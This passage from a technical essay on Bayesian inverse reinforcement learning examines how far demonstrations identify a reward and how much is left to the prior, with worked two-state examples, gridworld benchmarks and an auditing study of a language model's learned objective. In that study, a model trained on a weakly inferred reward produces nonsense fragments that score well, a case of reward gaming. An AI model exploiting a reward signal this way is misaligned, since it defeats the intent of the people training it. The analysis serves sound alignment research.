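The normal prior assigns 30% probability to rewards that satisfy both inequalities. Multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves both inequalities, so the demonstrations don't determine the reward's scale either. The rewards that satisfy them fill a four-dimensional region, whereas those that fit a demonstrator with known β lie on a two-dimensional plane. The next table compares the prior variance that remains in the two cases.

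| | Demonstrator with known β | Optimal demonstrator who always moves |
|---|---|---|
| Each stay reward | 30% | 61% |
| Each move reward | 70% | 81% |
| R(1, stay) − R(1, move) | 10% | 47% |

In the closed environment, a learner who has watched the optimal demonstrator is 88% sure that moving is better, and watching more will not change that figure.

A fallible demonstrator's advantage as a teacher depends on the assumption that mistakes follow the exponential rule exactly, with a β that the learner knows (the case of an unknown β comes up later). Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about people who compare pairs of behaviours. Noisy comparisons reveal how much better one behaviour is because the noise has a particular form, and many other forms would not reveal this. If people's mistakes come from habit or misunderstanding instead, the learner will infer strengths of preference that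 those people don't have.

Optimal demonstrators also leave more states unvisited, because they never take suboptimal actions. If the demonstrator starts in state 1 and always stays there, the learner never sees a decision in state 2. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in such states are unconstrained, except that they cannot be high enough to have made going there worthwhile. So the learner can tell that state 2 is not worth the trip, but only the prior limits how bad it could be.

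The posterior mean can also give the wrong policy if the demonstrator is optimal but the learner assumes the exponential rule. Choi and Kim illustrate this with five states in a row and a discount of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the first action is optimal in every state. The learner sees the optimal action in every state, knows the three middle rewards, and has normal priors centred on the true values of the other two. But the best policy for its posterior mean chooses the wrong action in the first state. With a uniform prior, it chooses the wrong action in the first two states.

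The exponential rule causes this error. It never excludes a reward for which the observed actions were mistakes, and averaging over many such rewards can pull the mean out of the optimality region. The mean would have stayed inside under the strict likelihood, because linear inequalities that hold for every reward in a set also hold for their average. Choi and Kim recommend using the reward with the highest posterior density instead, which gives the right policy in this example. But the likelihood is constant along a shaping direction, so the location of that peak still depends on the prior.

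## How published reward posteriors treat what the data cannot settle

Researchers can calculate a reward posterior by hand only in tiny examples, so they approximate it by computer and check how close they came. A close match to the exact posterior is evidence that the computation works, but it doesn't measure how much of the posterior came from the demonstrations, because even the exact posterior can equal the prior along unidentified directions.

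### Sampling the exact posterior

Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm proposes a new reward function at every step, then solves the whole planning problem to find the action values used in the likelihood. In 2024 Bajgar and colleagues introduced ValueWalk, which instead proposes the action values Q and works out the reward from them with the Bellman equation. This takes far less computation than planning. The sampler weights each proposal by the likelihood, the prior density of the resulting reward, and a Jacobian determinant that depends only on which action is best in each state. When the states are finite and the transition probabilities are known, a long enough run gives samples from the exact posterior.

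In these coordinates, potential shaping at one state lowers all the action values there by the same amount. That changes neither the likelihood nor the determinant, so the prior alone controls how far the samples spread in that direction. In the two-state example, even a perfect run on unlimited demonstrations would leave the stay rewards with 30% of their prior variance and the move rewards with 70%.

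### One hundred gridworlds

Sampling is too slow for large problems, so *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces a faster method, QVIRL, which fits a joint normal distribution to the action values. QVIRL models the correlations between action values partly because adding the same constant to all of them does not change the likelihood.

They tested QVIRL on 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares. An agent can stay put or move in four directions, and 10% of the time a random action replaces the intended one. The reward depends only on the square, and each square's reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, which is also the learner's prior. The data are five demonstrations of at most five steps each, from a demonstrator whose β the learner knows. They also tested AVRIL, a variational method that Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar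 published in 2021, and used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. The last column below is the expected score of a learner who ignores the demonstrations and reports the prior.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% credible interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% | 90% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 | −2.52 |

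QVIRL matches the sampled posterior well on both measures, and AVRIL is badly overconfident. But the prior alone also gets 90% coverage, because the true rewards are drawn from it. Coverage in this test can therefore reveal a faulty computation, but it can't show whether a method has learned anything. The log density shows a little learning. ValueWalk's score is about 0.09 above the prior's, which is what normal posteriors with roughly 85% of the prior variance would achieve.

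The posteriors are wide because the learner saw at most 25 decisions, and more demonstrations could have removed nearly all of that variance. Because the reward depends only on the square and the agent can stay put, shaping has to use the same Φ on all connected squares. With the discount of 0.9, adding 0.1 to the reward of every ordinary square and 1 to every square that ends the episode raises all values by 1 and changes no choice. About 12 of the 64 squares end the episode, so by the same calculation as in the two-state example, unlimited demonstrations would leave about 8% of the prior variance for each of those squares and less than 0.1% for each of the others. (The exception is a terminal square surrounded by other terminal squares, because no choice depends on its reward.)

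The test is therefore good evidence about QVIRL's accuracy when little of the reward is unidentified. If the rewards had also depended on the action, a fifth of their dimensions would have been unidentified. QVIRL could have matched ValueWalk in that setting too, and both would have returned the prior along the shaping directions.

One would test dependence on the prior by drawing the rewards from one distribution and giving the learner another as its prior. This happens in the gridworlds only by accident, because their designers made the 10% of squares with the highest reward terminal and the learner's prior ignores this. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, the best policy for ValueWalk's mean reward has an expected return of 112 under the posterior but earns only 75 under the true reward. The mismatched prior may be one reason for this gap, and scaling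 each gridworld separately may be another.

The larger experiments, on a simulated lunar lander, highway driving and two Atari games, measure the return of the learned policy and how well it predicts held-out actions. Two rewards that differ only by shaping get the same score on both measures, so these results provide no information about the unidentified part of the reward. The prior standard deviation of the reward starts at 50 for the lander and 1 for the highway, to roughly match the size of each task's rewards, and training then adjusts it.

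### Too little variance

AVRIL's low coverage comes from its design. It learns a mean and a variance for each reward but only a single estimate for each action value Q, and a penalty with weight λ ties the two together through the Bellman equation. Because a single set of action values implies a single reward function, the more strictly the penalty enforces the equation, the less the reward can vary. This is true even along the shaping directions, where the variance should remain however much data there is.

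The QVIRL paper illustrates the problem in a gridworld of nine squares, with a prior standard deviation of 66 for each reward. With λ = 0.2, AVRIL reported a standard deviation below 0.2 in five squares where the sampled posterior had one between 40 and 64. The correct posterior thus kept between 37% and 94% of the prior variance in those squares, while AVRIL's kept almost none. With λ = 0.5, AVRIL's standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine squares, and with λ = 0.1 its posterior was essentially the prior.

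The developers of a competing method made this comparison, but they helped AVRIL by supplying the transition probabilities, which the original version does not use. For the 100 gridworlds, they also chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to the sampled posterior on ten separate gridworlds. AVRIL's posterior was still more than three times as far from ValueWalk's as QVIRL's was.

### Reward weights for a language model

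In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian reward inference to find out what objective a language model has learned from its training. They train a model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. For each prompt, they then pair a continuation from the trained model with one from the original model, and treat the trained model's as preferred. Because the classifier's score is the known training reward, they can compare the inferred reward with it.

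They assume that the reward of a text is a weighted sum w·x, where x is a list of features taken from the language model's internal states. The prior for the weights is normal with mean zero and the same variance σ₀² for each, independently. If Δx is the difference in features between two continuations, the probability of preferring the first is

1/(1 + e^(−αw·Δx))

with α fixed. Like AVRIL and QVIRL, the method is variational, but it treats the weights as independent in the posterior as well.

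The inferred reward ranked 75% of pairs correctly with Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion parameters) and 77% with Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). On a second task, where the preferred text was the more helpful one, accuracy was about 73% for both models. Bou and colleagues also trained the original model on the mean inferred reward. When they had inferred the reward from only the first fifth of the pairs, the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. With more pairs, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as when they trained on the classifier itself.

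These are good results for the mean reward as a training signal. The paper also claims that the posterior's variance "directly quantifies the degree of non-identifiability". Its main evidence is the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which measures the volume of the posterior. This fell to −897 over five rounds of updating, each using the previous posterior as its prior, compared with −196 for a single round.

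### What the variance measures

Since each text is a single action, potential shaping plays no part here. The unidentified directions are combinations of weights for which Δx is always zero, so that the paired texts never differ in the corresponding combination of features. Under the independent prior, the exact posterior variance along such a direction is σ₀². Along a direction the data do inform, it is approximately

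1 / (1/σ₀² + k)

where k is the precision that the comparisons supply, provided that the direction can be treated separately from the others. The table gives this variance for two priors.

| Precision from the data | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0, unidentified | 1 | 0.01 |
| k = 4, identified but with few useful comparisons | 0.2 | 0.0096 |
| k = 400, identified with many | 0.0025 | 0.002 |

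An unidentified direction with a tight prior can have a posterior variance of 0.01, while an identified direction with a loose prior and little data can have one of 0.2. An auditor who used variance to measure non-identifiability would wrongly conclude that the second direction is less identified than the first.

The ratio of posterior to prior variance in each direction is more informative. It is 100% for the unidentified direction under either prior. For the middle direction it is 20% under the loose prior but 96% under the tight one, so a tight prior can make a weakly informed direction look unidentified. More data would lower the 96% but not the 100%. Refitting under another prior also helps. Moving from the tight prior to the loose one multiplies the posterior variance by 100 in the unidentified direction, by 21 in the middle one and by 1.25 in the third. Bou and colleagues report neither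 comparison.

The log-determinant combines all directions into one number, so it can fall without limit even if some directions keep their prior variance. It also depends on the prior and on the number of weights. The internal states of Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 components, so with one weight for each, halving σ₀² would lower the prior's log-determinant by 1,420, about twice the difference between −196 and −897. Bou and colleagues take the larger model's lower value, −1,285, as a sign of better identification. But its states have 4,096 components, so with one weight for each, its geometric mean variance per weight is higher, at about 0.73 compared with 0.65 for the smaller model.

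Splitting the data into rounds cannot improve identification either. Under Bayes' rule, updating five times, on a fifth of the data each time, gives the same posterior as updating once on all of it. If the two versions used the same pairs, the gap between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation, perhaps because the sequential version ran five times as many optimisation steps. If the single round used fewer pairs, the gap partly reflects the sequential version's extra data. Either way, the gap does not measure what would remain unidentified with unlimited pairs of this kind.

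Treating the weights as independent causes a more serious problem. Suppose Δx is always the same for two features, so that the data inform only the sum of their weights. Let both prior variances be 1 and let the data supply a precision of 99 about the sum. The exact posterior variance of the difference between the weights is 2, unchanged from the prior. But the best independent normal approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01, so the difference has a variance of 0.02. With more data this would shrink towards zero, although the data contain no information about the difference. Features from a language model's internal states are often strongly correlated, so the reported contraction could include directions like this one. The ratio test therefore needs a posterior with a full covariance matrix. A simpler first step, which requires no prior, is to look for directions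 in which Δx hardly varies.

The paper's other use of the variance is better supported. The variance of a text's reward was much better than the toxicity classifier at identifying texts with irrelevant inserted keywords, scoring 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It also correlated at 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data. But if every weight had the same variance, the variance of the reward would be proportional to the squared length of x, which is itself a distance from the average training text. The prior alone might therefore give a similar correlation. The variance is useful for flagging unfamiliar text, but it isn't evidence that the data have reduced the ambiguity in the reward.

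For future work, Bou and colleagues suggest structured priors, such as one that gives high probability to most weights being zero, to improve identifiability. Such a prior could give better estimates if it is right, but the same sets of weights would still make the pairs equally probable.

### Averaging, centring and guarding against the worst

A learner that has to act can choose the policy with the highest expected return averaged over the rewards compatible with the data. Because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, this is also the best policy for the mean reward, so the prior affects the decision only through that mean.

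*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) explicitly uses a prior to supply what the demonstrations leave out. In one example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The demonstrator knows where the gold is and always opens that door, while the learner doesn't know but can listen first. Since the demonstrator never listens, the demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for listening, so the designer states a prior for it. The reward is 10 for the gold and −100 for the tiger, so opening a door at random has an expected return of −45γ. If listening always reveals the tiger and carries a penalty c, listening first returns 10γ − c. At γ = 0.9, listening first is better whenever the expected penalty is below 49.5, so designers with very different priors would make the same choice.

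Where nobody has such knowledge, a common choice is a uniform prior on every reward between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that this prior favours some policies over others before any demonstration. The independent normal prior in the two-state example does too, giving a 30% probability that always moving is optimal and a 13% probability that always staying is. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct a bounded set of rewards in which each policy the expert might demonstrate has the same volume of compatible rewards. The learner then plans with the centroid, which is the average of the compatible rewards in that set. They derive a formula for it.

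This removes one arbitrary preference, but the new prior is flat over policies in a particular environment. Moving a door in that environment would generally change the prior over what the same person wants. This prior is a reasonable default for a learner with no other information, and it has the same limits as other flat priors.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the output that minimizes the largest possible loss over all rewards compatible with the feedback. In their example, a learner uses six pieces of feedback about how a person values three objects on a road to estimate how much more that person values one driving policy than another. The true difference is 0.39, but under the compatible rewards it could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy the person prefers.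 The method reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary compatible reward, as many methods do, could lead to an error of 1.64.

The table compares the three approaches in the two-state example after the door closes. The demonstrations showed that moving was worth 1 more than staying while the door was open. Suppose the learner can now also ask the demonstrator which action is better, at a penalty of 0.5 per step. The middle column uses a simple version of the centroid that weights all compatible rewards between −3 and 3 equally.

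| | Averaging with the normal prior | Centre of the compatible rewards | Worst compatible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying minus value of moving | −1 on average | −1 on average | −3 to 1 |
| Probability that staying is better | 1.3% | 14% | Not defined |
| Loss per step from moving | 0.002 expected | 0.045 expected | Up to 1 |
| Choice | Move | Move | Ask |

The first two columns have the same mean and action, but the probability of a mistake differs tenfold, and more demonstrations with the door open would not reduce that gap. The worst-case rule selects asking because a certain loss of 0.5 is smaller than a possible loss of 1. If the bounds were −1.5 and 1.5, staying could never be better, and this rule would select moving too. It therefore depends on the bounds as heavily as averaging depends on the prior. In the centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli call worst-case methods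 potentially too conservative and note that it is unclear what bias the bounds introduce and that the optimisation is generally hard.

QVIRL also tests a compromise, choosing the policy with the best average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. With ValueWalk's samples, this raised the average in those cases only from 60 to 62 and left the true return at about 75. Cautious rules like this still take their worst cases from the posterior, so a prior that makes a harmful reward very improbable will also keep it out of the worst 10%.

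### Reporting a set of payoffs

Some economists report a set alongside the posterior. In *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Norets and Shimizu (2023) model the random shocks as a flexible mixture of extreme-value distributions, where the standard model assumes a single one. This leaves the payoffs only partially identified, even when they have a simple form.

Their posterior converges to the conditional prior given the choice probabilities. This prior is hard to describe because it depends on the solution of a planning problem, so they also report the range of the target over all parameter values whose choice probabilities lie in a 95% credible region. This range is the union that Moon and Schorfheide describe.

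In their simulation, 100 people decide over eight periods whether to see a doctor and whether to miss work. The true shocks come from a mixture of two extreme-value distributions, so the standard model is wrong. The table gives 95% intervals for the expected number of doctor visits, now and if visits were free.

| | True value | Standard model | Flexible model | Range over the credible region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
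| Current prices | 1.49 | 1.15 to 1.55 | 1.17 to 1.58 | 0.99 to 1.84 |
| Free visits | 2.31 | 1.46 to 1.94 | 1.28 to 2.18 | 1.10 to 3.99 |

At current prices the choice probabilities determine the number of visits, so the target is identified and the two models give nearly the same estimate. Free visits are a new environment, like the closed door. With free visits, the standard model misses the truth by a wide margin, the flexible model's credible interval misses it narrowly, and only the range contains the truth. The flexible model's point estimate, 1.72, is hardly better than the standard model's 1.70, so its main advantage is that its results reflect more of the uncertainty.

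Like most such unions, the range is conservative. Even at current prices it is twice as wide as the credible interval, so part of its width for free visits is unrelated to identification. It can also be too narrow, because Norets and Shimizu compute it from the smallest and largest values among their posterior samples, and the sampler may miss some compatible values. They found that moderate changes to the prior did not substantively change their results.

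An analyst could make the same report for ValueWalk, because each sample of Q implies a set of choice probabilities. But if rewards depend on the action and have a normal prior, the range for a single reward would keep widening as the sampler ran. The analyst would have to set bounds first or report a quantity that shaping does not change.

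## What enlarges or shrinks the part that demonstrations cannot reach

In the examples so far, the learner knew how consistently the demonstrator chooses, how they discount the future and how they plan. If the learner has to infer any of these along with the reward, more explanations fit the same demonstrations, and more of the answer depends on the prior. New data reduce this dependence only if their likelihood differs between explanations that the old data could not distinguish.

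### Unknown consistency

The consistency β affects the choice probabilities only through the product βQ. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k also multiplies Q by k, so the rewards kR with consistency β/k fit exactly as well as R with β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players in competitive games. Methods that infer the players' rewards usually treat consistency as known, and assuming the wrong value gives the inferred rewards the wrong scale.

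The table uses the two-state example again, with standard normal priors on the rewards and a demonstrator who moves 73% of the time in each state. The learner considers three values of β equally likely, whatever the rewards are. The last two columns are for state 1 with the door closed.

| β | Prior | After unlimited demonstrations | Expected advantage of moving | Probability that moving is better |
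|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 40% | 2 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 33% | 44% | 1 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 33% | 16% | 0.5 | 87% |

The probability of β = 2 falls because a demonstrator that consistent would usually make more lopsided choices if the rewards were the size the prior expects. The demonstrations therefore inform β only indirectly, through the prior on rewards. Doubling that prior's standard deviation would raise the probability of β = 0.5 from 40% to 68%, and no number of demonstrations would show which prior is right.

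The learner doesn't need to know the scale to find the best action for this one person, but it does to weigh the reward against something else, such as another person's reward or a fee. With a fee of 0.75 per move, moving is still better on average if β is 0.5 or 1, but not if β is 2.

A known payment can reveal the scale. In a single choice between two options, adding a bonus c to the first raises the log odds of choosing it from βd to β(d + c), so dividing the increase by c gives β. This works if the person values the bonus at exactly c.

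Adding more demonstrators in the same environment is less useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard method for combining demonstrators of different skill that fixes a β for each in advance and fits one reward to all of them. But potential shaping doesn't change any demonstrator's behaviour in that environment, whatever their β, so the combined demonstrations leave the same directions unidentified.

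### Unknown discounting

The discount γ causes a similar problem. In the two-state example, for every γ, some reward function fits the 73% record. Given that record, the learner's posterior probability that moving is better with the door closed is 98.7% at γ = 0.5 but only 93% at γ = 0.9.

People may not discount by a constant factor at all. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes them better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, while going home has a reward of zero. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth

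−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so at the start it beats going home. But once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. Someone who does not foresee this change buys the membership and never uses it. Someone who does foresee it never buys one, and someone who sticks to the original plan exercises.

All three have the same reward function and discounting. A learner who saw the first person and assumed optimal behaviour with a constant discount factor would have to conclude that buying a membership is at least as pleasant as going home.

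Knowing how the demonstrator discounts future rewards doesn't solve the problem if the learner plans with different discounting, for example to be more patient on the person's behalf. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two ways of discounting give different weight to the next step, then in almost any environment with a limited horizon, every true reward has a rival that produces the same demonstrations but different optimal behaviour under the new discounting. Like their earlier results on transfer, the theorem shows that such rivals exist but doesn't show how probable they are.

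### Opposite rewards, same behaviour

The ambiguity is greatest when the learner doesn't know how the demonstrator plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Every reward function can then be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

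The same idea yields opposite rewards. For any planner p, let the reversed planner −p flip the sign of the reward and then plan as p would. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so a person who pursues R competently behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, since both explanations predict the same behaviour in all of them.

One natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program for any pair that fits is nearly a program for the behaviour as well, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

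| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere | They want nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They never make a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They always do what they least want |

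A realistic account of the person has to contain much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price they will pay for wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this information goes well beyond the behaviour itself. If a realistic account needs 1,000 more bits than an absurd one, a prior that halves the probability for each bit makes the realistic account 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable.

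The result about opposite rewards is weaker than it may sound. Reversing the planner and the reward changes the program's length by only a few bits, but ten bits shift the odds by a factor of about 1,000. However, the programming language determines which of the two explanations gets this advantage.

### Evidence about how people plan

Any inference about someone's reward therefore needs assumptions about their planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and say that behaviour alone cannot supply them. They also observe that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share such assumptions.

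Other evidence can bear on these assumptions, so they need not be arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want him to win because she is attracted to him and thinks his hand is better. These two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were above 50%, we would conclude that she wants the money. If she had estimated them from Bob's confident manner and called because they were below 50%, we would conclude that she wants him to win. But we would need to know what the steps in her reasoning refer to, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

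Tasks with known rewards are a more practical source of information about planning. If someone plays a puzzle for a prize, their errors show how they plan, and a learner can use that planner to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. This still assumes that they plan the same way in both settings, which may be false but can be checked against evidence. Skalse and Abate (2024) review attempts to improve models of how people plan. Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human bias can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that better models reduce them. Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, but ran into considerable practical difficulties.

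### A second environment

When the planner is known, demonstrations from a different environment can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose the learner in the two-state example also watches the demonstrator with the door closed, so that both actions in state 1 lead back to state 1. Actions in state 2 work as before. Shaping with a potential Φ leaves behaviour unchanged when the door is open, and shaping with a potential Ψ leaves it unchanged when the door is closed:

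| Reward | Change with the door open | Change with the door closed |
|---|---|---|
| R(1, stay) | −0.5Φ(1) | −0.5Ψ(1) |
| R(1, move) | 0.5Φ(2) − Φ(1) | −0.5Ψ(1) |
| R(2, stay) | −0.5Φ(2) | −0.5Ψ(2) |
| R(2, move) | 0.5Φ(1) − Φ(2) | 0.5Ψ(1) − Ψ(2) |

A change in the reward is undetectable in both environments only if the two columns match in every row. The first row requires Ψ(1) = Φ(1) and the third Ψ(2) = Φ(2). The second row then gives Φ(1) = Φ(2), and the fourth is redundant. The two unidentified planes therefore meet in a single line, made up of the changes that add the same constant to all four rewards.

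That line points in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), whose squared length is 4, so each reward keeps 1/4 of its prior variance. The constant cancels from every difference between rewards, so the learner knows these differences exactly.

| Prior variance kept | Door open | Door closed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(1, stay) | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| R(1, move) | 70% | 45% | 25% |
| R(2, stay) | 30% | 27% | 25% |
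| R(2, move) | 70% | 82% | 25% |
| R(1, stay) − R(1, move) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| R(2, move) − R(1, move) | 90% | 73% | 0% |

The learner can infer little from either environment alone about how moving out of state 2 compares with moving in state 1, but the two environments together determine the difference completely.

Demonstrations now correct the learner's confident mistake from the earlier example. Staying in state 1 is better for that demonstrator by 0.5, so with the door closed and β = 1, it stays 62% of the time. About 40 such decisions would typically bring the learner from 98.7% confidence that moving is better to even odds, and 200 would make it more than 99% sure that staying is better.

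### How different the environments must be

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general test in the same terms. Two environments fail to identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first gives the same result as shaping it with another in the second, excluding constant potentials. Cao and colleagues prove that without such a match, behaviour in both environments determines the reward up to a constant.

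Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this test into a calculation. With n states, each environment has n shaping directions, so two environments give a matrix with 2n columns, one for each direction. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, which means the environments have only one direction in common. The matrix in the two-state example has rank 3, so it meets this condition. For three environments, a larger matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

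The environments can satisfy this condition and still be too similar to help much. Suppose the door jams on 1% of attempts to leave state 1, instead of being closed. The rank is still 3, but a change in the unidentified direction now affects the demonstrator's choices only about a hundredth as strongly, so the learner needs roughly 10,000 times as many decisions for the same precision. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how close the system of equations is to losing rank. Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, so they give a separate condition for when those probabilities are estimated.

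The second demonstrator can also act in the same environment with a different discount. With the door open, Rolland and colleagues' condition for this case holds, so demonstrators with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 would together reveal every difference between the rewards. The learner must know both discounts, and the demonstrators must share a reward function, which is a strong assumption about two people.

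A deadline can also narrow down the reward, even with a single demonstrator. At the last step nothing comes later, so the choice in each state depends only on immediate rewards. Choices one step earlier then show how the states they could lead to compare. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies the reward up to a constant. These include that the reward does not change over time and that the learner knows any reward paid at the end.

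Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the person demonstrates in. Rolland and colleagues consider states that include a variable nobody can influence, such as the weather. Adding 5 to every reward on sunny days changes no decision, so demonstrations never reveal how much the person likes sunshine. The learner does not need to know this until it has to choose between a sunny place and a rainy one.

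### When the learner can choose the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner design the environments. They assume that the demonstrator never errs and that rewards depend only on the state. The learner first finds the best and worst states by having the demonstrator choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each environment. Then, in every other state, it offers the demonstrator a choice between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α until the demonstrator is nearly indifferent, the learner places each state on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

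Each environment halves the remaining range of possible rewards for all the states at once, so about 20 environments are enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01. The zero point and unit of the reward scale remain arbitrary, but neither affects what an optimal demonstrator does in any environment.

Few experimenters have that much control. Amin and Singh also study a learner that can only put up walls in a 10 by 10 maze, where one square has a reward of 10, five have 1 and the rest have none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward still averaged more than 5, even for the best of the many methods they tried. They propose choosing each further maze to be the one guaranteed to exclude the largest volume of possible rewards, and note that any prior can serve as the measure of volume.

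The choice of environment can matter more than the number of demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same reward features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned only in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner is also a player, and its moves create the different environments in which it observes the other player.

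### Fixing one payoff in every state

Economists often have only one environment, so they fix the payoff of a reference action, as Magnac and Thesmar do. In the version Kang presents, the analyst sets that action's reward to zero in every state. Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction, because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent.

That is true of behaviour in the observed environment, but not of predictions for a new one. If the analyst sets both stay rewards to zero in the two-state example, the 73% record implies that moving has a reward of 1 in each state. The analyst is then certain that moving is better by 1 with the door closed, when staying is actually better by 0.5. With the normal prior, the analyst still gave staying a 1.3% chance of being better.

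Setting one reward to zero would have been harmless, since it only fixes the constant that no demonstration reveals. Setting the second to zero as well assumes that staying is equally rewarding to the demonstrator in both states, which cannot be tested against the record. Fixing a payoff is easier to justify when its value comes from outside the model. In studies of when a bus company replaces an engine, for example, the price of a new engine may be on an invoice.

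### Which query to make next

By the updating rule, demonstrations in the same environment carry no information about η once φ is known. For a learner that can choose what to observe, it helps to split the variance of the target in two:

Var(θ | data) = E[Var(θ | φ) | data] + Var(E(θ | φ) | data)

As demonstrations in the same environment accumulate, the second term shrinks to zero and the first tends to Var(θ | φ₀), the variance of the conditional prior at the true φ.

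A learner that chooses queries by total variance alone can waste all of them. Suppose it already knows the behaviour with the door open, and can next observe either another decision there or a choice between two unrelated options whose difference in value has a variance of 0.5. R(2, move) has a variance of 0.7, so a learner that selects the largest variance will observe another decision with the door open. This teaches it nothing and leaves the variance at 0.7, so it will keep making the same query and never observe the other choice.

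A better rule compares the predictions of different rewards drawn from the posterior. With the door open, they all predict that the demonstrator will move 73% of the time, so the next decision cannot distinguish between them. With the door closed, 95% of them predict a probability of moving between 53% and 87%, so a decision there would be informative.

A learner may decline an informative query because it expects to gain too little from the answer. The learner that is 98.7% sure about the closed door expects that knowing the truth would gain it only 0.002 per step, or 0.004 in total with a discount of 0.5. If watching the demonstrator there reduced its reward by 0.01, it would decline to watch and go on to lose 1 by moving. With the prior that weighted all compatible rewards between −3 and 3 equally, it would expect to gain up to 0.09 and might well choose to watch. The conditional prior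 can thus keep a learner from collecting the data that would correct it. The rank condition does not involve a prior, so a designer can use it to choose environments before the learner has any beliefs about the reward.
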